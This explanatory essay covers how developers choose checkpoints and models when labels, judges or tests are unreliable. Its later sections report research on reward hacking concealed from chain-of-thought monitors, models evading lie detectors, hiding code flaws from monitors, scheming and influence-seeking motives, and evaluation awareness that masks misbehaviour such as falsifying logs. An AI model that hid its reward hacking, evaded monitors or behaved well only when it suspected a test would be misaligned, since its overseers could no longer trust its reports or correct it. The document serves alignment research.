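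This rises with a as long as e is below (k − 1)/k, so apart from sampling noise the labels still rank models correctly. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the formula becomes 0.044 + 0.556a. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 48.9%, and one with 70% scores 43.3%. Both scores are far below the true accuracies, but the better checkpoint still scores higher. The wrong labels shrink its lead from 10 points to 5.6, and the developer needs about four times as many validation examples to detect it equally reliably.

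Now suppose that only 10% of the labels are wrong, but the annotators consistently call wolves huskies. A checkpoint that names every animal correctly matches 90% of the labels, while one that has learned the annotators' mistake matches all of them. Selecting by agreement with the labels would pick the second checkpoint, although its true accuracy is 90%. The strong models in the weak-to-strong experiments could also gain agreement with their weak supervisors by learning the supervisors' mistakes.

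### When predictions become unsettled

Validation also costs training data, because the model can't learn from examples that the developer holds back. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave, which needs no validation set. It works as follows:

1. After each epoch, record the class the model predicts for every training example.
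2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
4. Stop after several checks without a new low, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest average so far.

If the smoothed counts are 900, 600, 420, 380, 450 and 520, the developer keeps the fourth checkpoint.

The rule relies on the order in which networks tend to learn. A network first learns simple patterns that many examples share, and its predictions settle. It then starts to fit the mislabelled examples, which disturbs its predictions on the others. In the main experiment, after its best point, the network could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labelled examples consistently over eight epochs. Later, the network memorises individual labels and its predictions settle again, so the rule has to use the first low point instead of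 waiting for the lowest.

Yuan and colleagues tested the rule on several image datasets and one text dataset, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. On average, the chosen checkpoint's accuracy was less than one percentage point below the best in the run. Differences of a few tenths of a point are not reliable here, because in two settings the chosen checkpoints have a higher average accuracy than the best ones, which is impossible if both averages come from the same runs.

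On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, stopping with Label Wave gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when a fifth of the data was held out for validation. Most of this gain seems to come from the extra training examples. When the model using Label Wave was also trained without that fifth, it reached about 79.4%, only half a point more than with validation.

The method doesn't suit data with few or no wrong labels, because the count may then have no useful low point. Yuan and colleagues say early stopping may be unnecessary then, but a developer who doesn't know how many labels are wrong can't tell whether this applies.

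Systematic errors could be a more serious problem. A network can learn to call every wolf a husky as easily as any other simple pattern, so its predictions may not become unsettled. In some of the tests, the label errors depended on the image, and the rule still came within a percentage point of the best checkpoint. But the best checkpoint was sometimes poor. With 80% of the labels wrong, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 37.5% when the errors were random.

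### When the gradients look like noise

An older rule, from *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017), uses the gradients that training already computes. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and training uses it to decide which way to move the weight. The rule is based on the fact that a training set is only a sample of all possible data, so even if the model had the best weights for all possible data, its average gradient on the sample would not be exactly zero.

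The rule therefore stops training when the gradients are no larger than sampling error would produce. If weight k has an average gradient g_k over M examples, and the gradients of the individual examples have a standard deviation s_k, the rule stops when

average over all weights of g_k² / (s_k²/M) < 1

For example, if 100 gradients have a standard deviation of 2, the sampling error of their average is 0.2. An average of 0.5 has a squared ratio to that error of 6.25, so it probably points in a useful direction. An average of 0.1 has a squared ratio of 0.25 and could easily be noise.

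The rule helps most when data are scarce. On a breast-cancer dataset with 200 examples available for training, Mahsereci and colleagues compared it with holding out 60 of them for validation. The validation loss fell throughout the run, so it provided no stopping point. The run using the gradient rule trained on all 200 examples, and its test loss when it stopped was lower than the other run ever reached.

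The gradient rule's advantage was smaller on handwritten digits, where the validation set had 10,000 images and gave accurate estimates. The rule did as well or better in three of four runs. In the fourth, it stopped slightly too early, with a test loss of about 0.12 instead of 0.09.

The rule assumes that training produces a better model before it reaches the lowest training loss. Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights for which this was false, and the rule stopped too early. The rule estimates the size of the sampling error but not its direction.

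This rule would also fail to detect consistent label errors. If the annotators label a thousand wolves as huskies, those examples push the weights in similar directions, and the gradient doesn't look like noise. The experiments are also small by current standards, since the largest network had about 12 million weights, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

### Looking at the hardest training questions

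In reinforcement learning, the developer already has a log of every training answer and its reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this log to choose between checkpoints without running new evaluations. The researchers reason that most training questions are easy for every checkpoint, so the hard ones should reveal more about which checkpoint is best.

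One method picks the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the questions where the model is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty on each question as the average of −ln(probability) over the words (strictly, word fragments) in the model's answers. For each checkpoint, it averages the rewards on the few per cent of questions with the highest uncertainty from the preceding 100 training steps.

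The tests covered three models with up to about a billion parameters, three sets of mathematics questions for training, and four benchmarks. The method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations. Averaging the published scores over models and training sets gives its gain over simply keeping the last checkpoint:

| Benchmark | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +1.5 |
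| Minerva Math | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | +2.8 |

The two larger gains are the least convincing. AMC 2023 has only about 50 questions, so one question is worth about two points. On MATH-500, Nguyen and colleagues used the benchmark's own scores to decide what percentage of questions to count as hard. This choice also means the method, as tested, used some validation data.

The score is noisy. At eight questions per step, 100 steps contain 800 questions, and the hardest 3% are only 24 of them. Each checkpoint is also scored on different questions, because its window covers a different part of training.

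The method needs no separate validation set, but it still depends on the training reward. In these experiments, a program assigned the reward by checking mathematical answers. If the model had learned to exploit the reward, as in the story-writing run, the scores would be unreliable.

### When conditions change

A developer may have good labels from the wrong conditions. A hospital, for example, might have labelled scans from three clinics and want a model for a fourth. Researchers call each source of data a domain, and domain generalisation is the problem of training a model that works on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways to select a model for this problem.

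The simplest method is to set aside part of the data from each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on all of these parts combined. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains. Alternatively, the developer can leave out one domain at a time, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the one left out. The developer then picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains with them on all the domains. This assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from each other.

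The remaining method selects a model using labelled data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle because the developer wouldn't normally have those labels. They allowed it only 20 evaluations on the new domain, one for each combination of settings, using the final checkpoint of each run.

They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples.

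| Selection method | Seven datasets | Colored MNIST | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leaving out one domain at a time | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Most of the differences come from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a handwritten digit's colour is linked to its label in a way that changes between domains. A model that relies on colour can do well in the old domains and badly in the new one. On the other six datasets, the three methods were within about two points of each other.

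The selection method can also affect which training method appears to work. Invariant risk minimisation is intended to make a model ignore correlations that change between domains. On Colored MNIST, it beat ordinary training by 11.7 points with oracle selection, which uses labels from the new domain, but was 0.2 points behind when the validation data came from the training domains. A developer without labels from the new domain could not obtain the benefit that the oracle result suggests.

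Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model. Later work looked for compromises. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also tries selecting models on a separate domain that is used for nothing else. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends that researchers who do use an oracle test on several new domains, because fitting a choice to several domains is harder than fitting it to one.

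#### When agreement predicts accuracy

Unlabelled examples from the new conditions are often easy to collect. They show how often two models give the same answer, though not directly whether either model is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this agreement can predict how accuracy will change.

Their work builds on an earlier finding about accuracy. If researchers plot many models' accuracy under the old conditions against their accuracy under new ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. The fit is best after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

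Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + c

Finding m and c this way requires labels from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. The developer can therefore estimate m and c from agreement and use them to predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old labelled data.

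On photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had m = 0.870 and c = −0.239. For a model with 95% accuracy on clear photographs, it predicts 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the prediction is about one point too high.

The agreement plot is mainly useful for checking whether the old ranking of models still applies. If the line slopes upwards, the best model under the old conditions should also be among the best under the new ones, and the developer can keep using the old validation set to choose a model. If the points are scattered, the old ranking probably no longer applies. The points were scattered for images of cancer tissue, where a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. Predictions for these images were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with about two or less on most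 datasets where the line fitted well.

The check also works with checkpoints from a single run, but less accurately. Its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points on a new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on a new version of ImageNet. These errors are about 2 and 1.75 times those for separately trained models. Neighbouring checkpoints often differ in accuracy by less than these errors, so the predictions can reveal a large decline but may not identify the best checkpoint.

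Baek and colleagues observed the pattern in experiments and don't claim that it is universal. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that it doesn't hold under some changes in conditions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studies the method for large pretrained models. Like the checkpoint-agreement rule described earlier, the method can mislead if the models share the same mistakes.

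### A judge can correlate well and choose badly

When labels are missing, many developers use a language model as a judge. They often check the judge by comparing its scores with trusted ones on a sample of answers and computing the correlation. A high correlation may say little about how well the judge selects, as this invented example shows:

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
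| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.95, because the judge correctly gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt. But a developer who uses this judge to choose between the two answers to each prompt will get the worse one both times.

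Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt came with four answers and a reference score for the quality of each. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated the answers from 0 to 100, and the one with the highest rating won. The measure of success was

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

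where each quality is an average over prompts. A recovery of 0% is no better than choosing at random, and 100% is a perfect choice every time.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

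GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs, which made matters worse. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use because some of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Landesberg reports that the benefit of direct comparison was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

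Choosing a checkpoint is a slightly different problem, because all the checkpoints can answer the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. Landesberg notes that overall measures can be suitable for comparing whole models.

But a developer can make the same mistake when testing a judge on checkpoints from many runs at once. The judge may achieve a high correlation by correctly rating every checkpoint of a large model above every checkpoint of a small one, even if it can't tell step 300 from step 460 of either run. A better test is to let the judge choose a checkpoint from each of several past runs that have some trusted evaluations, then compute the selection regret for each run. Some of those runs should have trained against a similar judge, because Landesberg's experiments used a judge that no model had learned to exploit.

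### Averaging checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several:

average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

where each θ is the full list of weights in one checkpoint. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, explain the benefit by treating each checkpoint as a point on a smooth path plus random error. If the errors are independent and have variance v, the error in the average has variance v/N. Averaging five checkpoints would therefore remove 80% of the variance.

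The errors of neighbouring checkpoints are probably correlated, though. If the errors of N checkpoints each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With five checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 16%.

Wang and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They used the rank correlation between training time and score to measure how consistently scores rose. Averaging the last four checkpoints raised this correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks, for example from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE and from 0.07 to 0.39 on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

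Steadier curves make it easier to see whether a model is still improving, but the measure gives its best score to a steady rise. That standard is reasonable in pretraining, where models usually keep getting better. In the story-writing run, a trustworthy curve would have fallen after step 320, and this measure would have counted the fall as instability.

Averaging checkpoints can also change which run looks best. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 1)². One run ends with checkpoints at 0.6 and 1.4, each with a loss of 0.16. Another ends with two checkpoints at 0.8, each with a loss of 0.04. The second run looks better, but the average of the first run's checkpoints is 1, which has a loss of zero. A developer who plans to average should therefore do so before comparing runs. They should also test the averaged model itself, because in a real network its behaviour is not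 simply the average of the checkpoints' behaviours.

Averaging makes the stopping decision less sensitive to a single step, but the developer still has to decide which checkpoints to include. It also can't correct an error that the checkpoints share. If all of them have learned to exploit the judge, their average probably will too. Wang and colleagues used averaged models only for evaluation and continued training from the latest ordinary checkpoint, an approach that lets a developer try averaging without affecting the run.

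### Looking for warning signs in the weights

Most of the signals discussed so far come from a model's answers, but answers to ordinary prompts may not reveal a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. The models that gave misaligned answers mainly when asked to use a code template are one example. A backdoor is a deliberate version of this, making a model behave differently when its input contains a secret cue. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input, but these may look normal unless the input contains the cue.

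*Watch the Weights* proposes monitoring and controlling fine-tuned language models by interpreting their weights. The weights don't change with the prompt, so the method doesn't need inputs that resemble the unknown training data. This is useful for models whose makers publish the weights but not the data, and it could help a developer who doesn't know what might trigger a harmful behaviour.

One way to turn weight changes into a stopping signal would be to compare their direction with that of a known bad change. The developer could fine-tune a copy of the starting model to misbehave and record how its weights changed, written v. If d is the change between the start of the real run and one of its checkpoints, then

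similarity = (d · v) / (length of d × length of v)

where d · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The result is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A rising similarity would be a reason to test the run more closely, perhaps before any harmful answer appears.

This approach could miss harmful checkpoints and flag harmless ones. Two kinds of harmful behaviour may change the weights in different directions, so low similarity to one bad example doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe. High similarity may come from something harmless learned in both runs, such as a style of answer. To set a threshold, the developer would need past checkpoints whose behaviour they had tested by other means.

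## Is selecting with a misalignment test safer than training against it?

A developer who has a test for misalignment can run it on a finished model and discard the model if it fails, or can penalise the model during training when it fails. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these approaches are very different, even though both favour models that pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on which signals developers should train on, discusses his argument. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

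### Why discarding failures can work

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time, and misaligned models fail it 90% of the time. The test is also easy to evade, because a small change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. On average, 1,000 runs would give these results:

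| | Runs | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 passing models are aligned, so discarding every model that fails raises the chance of ending up with an aligned one from 10% to 50%. Each run has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs (1/0.18) on average to get one that passes.

If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the weights change in whatever direction reduces the penalty. For a misaligned model, the easiest way to reduce it may be to hide the fault. Nearly all 1,000 models would then pass, and only about 10% of them would be aligned. This 10% is a guess about how training would behave, unlike the 50%, which is calculated from the assumptions.

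The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9, raising them from 1:9 to even. If misaligned models passed half the time, passing would multiply the odds by only 1.8, and a passing model would have about a 17% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

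### When the attempts succeed or fail together

The example assumes that each new idea has a 10% chance of working, whether or not earlier ones worked. Real ideas come from the same research community and use similar data and networks, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, because even misaligned models pass one time in ten. The released model then has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test.

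The developer can avoid this mistake by counting the failures. In the extreme case, a model that passes on the first run has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if one run fails first, and to about 1% if two do. Real attempts probably lie between this case and full independence, so each failure should somewhat lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

MacDermott's calculation also assumes that the test doesn't influence what the developer tries next. Developers usually look at why a model failed and change the training in response, which is the adaptive reuse of validation data described earlier. Studies of image classifiers found that such reuse did little harm, but this may not hold for models that can recognise when they are being tested, which image classifiers can't do.

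Accepting any model that passes a misalignment test is safer than picking the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of models are aligned and score between 80 and 95, 1% are misaligned but recognise the test and score 100, and the rest score below 60. With a pass mark of 80, 91% of passing models are aligned. But a developer who trains 100 models and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of keeping a misaligned model that recognised the test.

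### Do neighbouring checkpoints count as fresh attempts?

A developer with only one run might try the same method on its checkpoints, testing the last one and working backwards until one passes. MacDermott's argument is about separate runs, so any claim about how far it extends to checkpoints rests on analysis rather than evidence.

Neighbouring checkpoints usually shouldn't count as fresh attempts. If the model is misaligned at step 1,000, it probably was at step 990 too, and searching backwards gives it extra chances to pass, as with the insecure-code models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the last ten checkpoints of a run are all aligned, and that otherwise they are all misaligned. Suppose also that the test is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each checkpoint. An aligned run will almost certainly have a checkpoint that passes, but so will 65% of misaligned runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰).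 If a developer releases the first checkpoint to pass, it therefore has only about a 15% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if they test one checkpoint per run and release it only if it passes. If the test makes the same error on all ten checkpoints, the chance stays at 50%, because the extra tests only repeat the first result.

Going back to a much earlier checkpoint is closer to a fresh attempt if the misalignment appeared partway through the run. In the insecure-code experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 behaved quite differently from the final model, so the difference between the two checkpoints was not just chance variation in test results.

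Whether a run contains such a turning point may depend on the stage of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If that is right, checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage will mostly share the same safety properties, including any faults. They warn against assuming that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

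### When training on the test is the better choice

A penalty may hide misalignment in some models and prevent it in others, so it can change both parts of the formula, the odds before the test and the ratio of the pass rates. If the penalty makes the test useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model after one run, compared with 50% from selection, which takes more than five runs. If the penalty raises the share only to 30%, it is worse than selection when the test becomes useless, but slightly better, at 56%, if aligned models are still three times as likely to pass.

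So MacDermott's conclusion needs more support than a misaligned model's ability to easily learn to pass. A developer would also have to know what else the penalty does, which may depend on when the developer applies it. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a good result, so a penalty might shape its values before they become fixed. Once the model is capable and already has other values, the same penalty might only teach it to fake. This is plausible, but it relies on the speculative assumption that a model's values become fixed at some point.

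The number of runs the developer can afford also matters. A developer who relies on selection but can fund only one run has an 82% chance of getting a model that fails the test. If they would release it anyway, only the share of aligned models before any test matters, so a penalty that raises this share helps even if it makes the test useless.

Rather than just discarding failed runs, a developer can use them to learn which ideas to drop. Suppose that one of two ideas produces aligned models 20% of the time and the other never does. Models from the first will pass 26% of the time and models from the second 10%. If the developer notices the difference and drops the second idea, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 69%. However, noticing the difference takes several runs of each idea, and an idea that produces misaligned models which are good at passing would look just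 as promising.

### What happened when training penalised a signal

Google unintentionally produced some evidence on penalties in a small training run that penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. These shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

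If those solution features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while the rest fell from 89 to 80. A developer who chose a checkpoint by counting suspicious words would therefore have kept the last one, although it hacked more than the first.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, but this is only one comparison, and neither run used the reasoning for selection. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

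*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a similar finding from an earlier, deliberate experiment at OpenAI. Researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped showing it in its reasoning. The monitor could not see the model's actions, such as its edits to the code. One reader, Josh Levy, objected that this made concealment the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had seen everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier.

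Other experiments in the essay partly support this objection. FAR, a research organisation, trained models with a lie detector that reads their internal activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they mostly became honest, lying less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for moving away from the honest starting model also led to honesty.

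Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code from monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code. If the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model wrote arguments that the flaws were harmless. When Anthropic trained it against both monitors at once, the model could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning.

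These results show that training against a test doesn't always reduce the chance of an aligned model to the base rate. The outcome depends on whether hiding a fault is easier than removing it, and a strong detector or several different ones can make hiding harder. Kaufmann and colleagues, whom the essay also cites, suggest a way to predict the outcome. They found that penalizing a model's reasoning makes the reasoning less informative when the penalty conflicts with the reward for the final answer. Google's accident fits this pattern, since the growth in hacking suggests that the task reward was still reinforcing it.

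### Keeping some tests out of training

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends that a developer with several misalignment tests train on some and reserve others for evaluation. Its reason is that even a misaligned model would be expected to pass a test used in its training, so passing is little evidence of alignment.

If a developer has two tests with MacDermott's error rates, keeps both out of training, and their errors are independent, passing both raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 90%. However, only 9% of runs pass both, or about one in 11. If the developer instead trains on one test and this makes it useless as evidence, the training must raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% for a model that passes the other test to have the same 90% chance of being aligned. Raising the share to 30% gives a 79% chance, but 34% of runs would pass the remaining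 test, which could matter more to a developer who can afford only three or four runs.

All of this assumes that the two tests fail on different models. If both are probes, small classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations, a model that learns to disguise those signs from one may also disguise them from the other, so reserving the second would gain little. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in the essay, thinks a developer who trains against a probe with fixed weights could probably train a new one afterwards and still get useful results. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model might then learn to represent deception in a way that no probe can easily detect.

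The developer also has to decide what to do when a reserved test finds a fault. Adding a penalty for the fault would turn the test into a training signal. The essay favours more targeted responses, such as repairing the task that rewarded the behaviour, or describing the fault as a general principle and training the model to reason about that principle. It gives more support to training away careless work and reward hacking than to training away scheming, which is deliberate deception in pursuit of a hidden goal. It advises developers not to deploy a model they catch scheming.

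The essay concludes that developers should probably train on some of these signals, and maybe many. This is partly because it considers current models, which were trained on imperfect signals, mostly well aligned. Someone who thinks current models only look aligned would draw a different conclusion from the same history.

### Which motives survive a held-out test?

Even a test that is never used in training affects which models a company releases. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, analyses this effect as part of a broader theory. They treat a model's behaviour as the result of many patterns of computation. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A "motivation" is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. The term is used to predict behaviour and doesn't imply that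 the network has feelings or an explicit list of goals.

Consider a coding model whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing a reward model. Three kinds of motivation could lead to the highest reward:

- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that closely causes it. The most familiar example is a reward-seeker, which aims at the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be deployed.
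- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing every test and flattering the reward model, which together produce the rewarded behaviour.

All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. If the reward has flaws, a model that does what the developer intends is at a disadvantage because it won't exploit them. For example, when a test case is wrong, the honest solution fails it and loses reward.

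Held-out tests also disadvantage some of the bad motives. In an "honest test", the developer truthfully offers the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developer will respond by removing this tendency. An influence-seeker, a fitness-seeker that aims to keep its influence over the deployed model's behavior, declines because accepting could prevent its deployment. A schemer has the same reason to decline.

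An invented set of 100 models shows the effect on selection. Suppose that the test fails 90% of reward-seekers but only 10% of the others:

| Motivation | Before the test | After the test | Share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 20 | 18 | 43% |
| Reward-seeking | 60 | 6 | 14% |
| Influence-seeking | 20 | 18 | 43% |

Selection has more than doubled both the share of models with the intended motivation and the share of influence-seekers. Influence-seekers were a quarter of the misaligned models before the test and are three-quarters afterwards. Repeating this test would remove more reward-seekers but never change the ratio of intended models to influence-seekers. Selection can therefore make alignment more likely while also making any failure more likely to be of a dangerous kind.

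Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that a developer who keeps selecting away visible misalignment may end up with influence-seekers, schemers or reward-seekers that have learned to distrust honest tests. This can happen even if the developer keeps the tests out of training, because a change to training can make models better at spotting tests in general. The developer should find out why a change improved the test results before relying on it.

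Competition makes selection harder. If every run produces a misaligned model, the models will keep failing a test that has been kept out of training, and the developer must release a model with known faults, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors. This resembles MacDermott's case with a 1% base rate, where selection is sound in principle but rarely yields an aligned model that passes.

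#### Limits and objections

Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that training will produce whichever motive earns the most reward. Current models don't reach the highest possible reward, and much of their behaviour still comes from pretraining. The order of events in training may also matter. For example, if training punishes a crude cheat early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. They say their theory would be much less useful if such order effects were strong, or if AI systems designed their successors in fine detail.

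Readers raised further objections. One said that the theory leaves out reflection, in which a model reasons about its own goals and revises them. Another disputed the argument that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals lead to scheming, writing that counting goals shows little unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. A third pointed out that companies also shape motives directly, for example by training models on documents about their intended character. The reply was that this too can be treated as a form of selection, though a complicated one.

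Experiments have so far tested parts of the theory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For traits that don't change as they are passed on, it reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

If half of a model's answers have some trait, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%. The trait doesn't have to help with the task, as long as it tends to accompany reward. The paper tracked a model's internal features during reinforcement learning on school mathematics and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker. That supports the basic mechanism, but a feature in a network is much simpler than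 a motive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. To detect it, Apollo Research and OpenAI teach a model that its grader likes one thing and that another authority, such as the user or the law, likes something else. They then measure how the model's preferences shift, starting from different checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on one model can't settle the question, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

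### The same test at a later checkpoint

Selection also assumes that a pass means the same thing for every candidate. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption within a single run, because a later checkpoint may recognise that it is being tested when an earlier one did not.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On alignment tests that were not used in training, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't voicing the same suspicion everywhere.

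They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when the scenario includes no mention of either. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. It also increased in scenarios where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports the same two figures from Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI, along with evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour. The model took covert harmful actions more often when the researchers removed the suspicion from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted suspicious reasoning from another transcript. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because deleting the words doesn't fully remove the underlying awareness.

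This could mislead someone choosing a checkpoint. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. With awareness at 2%, it misbehaves in 19.6% of test scenarios. At a later checkpoint, with awareness at 20.6%, it misbehaves in 15.9%. The later checkpoint looks almost four percentage points safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. The difference would be larger if the model also recognised some tests without saying so.

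Real models don't fit this account exactly, because a model can suspect a test and still misjudge what the tester wants. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 in a scenario where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. They found that o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Later safety training did not reliably remove the habit. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3 on three of the scenarios:

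| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A high score prevents deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log scenario, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have still reasoned about the grader but no longer written this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which. A developer comparing these two checkpoints would need to know this to judge whether the improvement is real.

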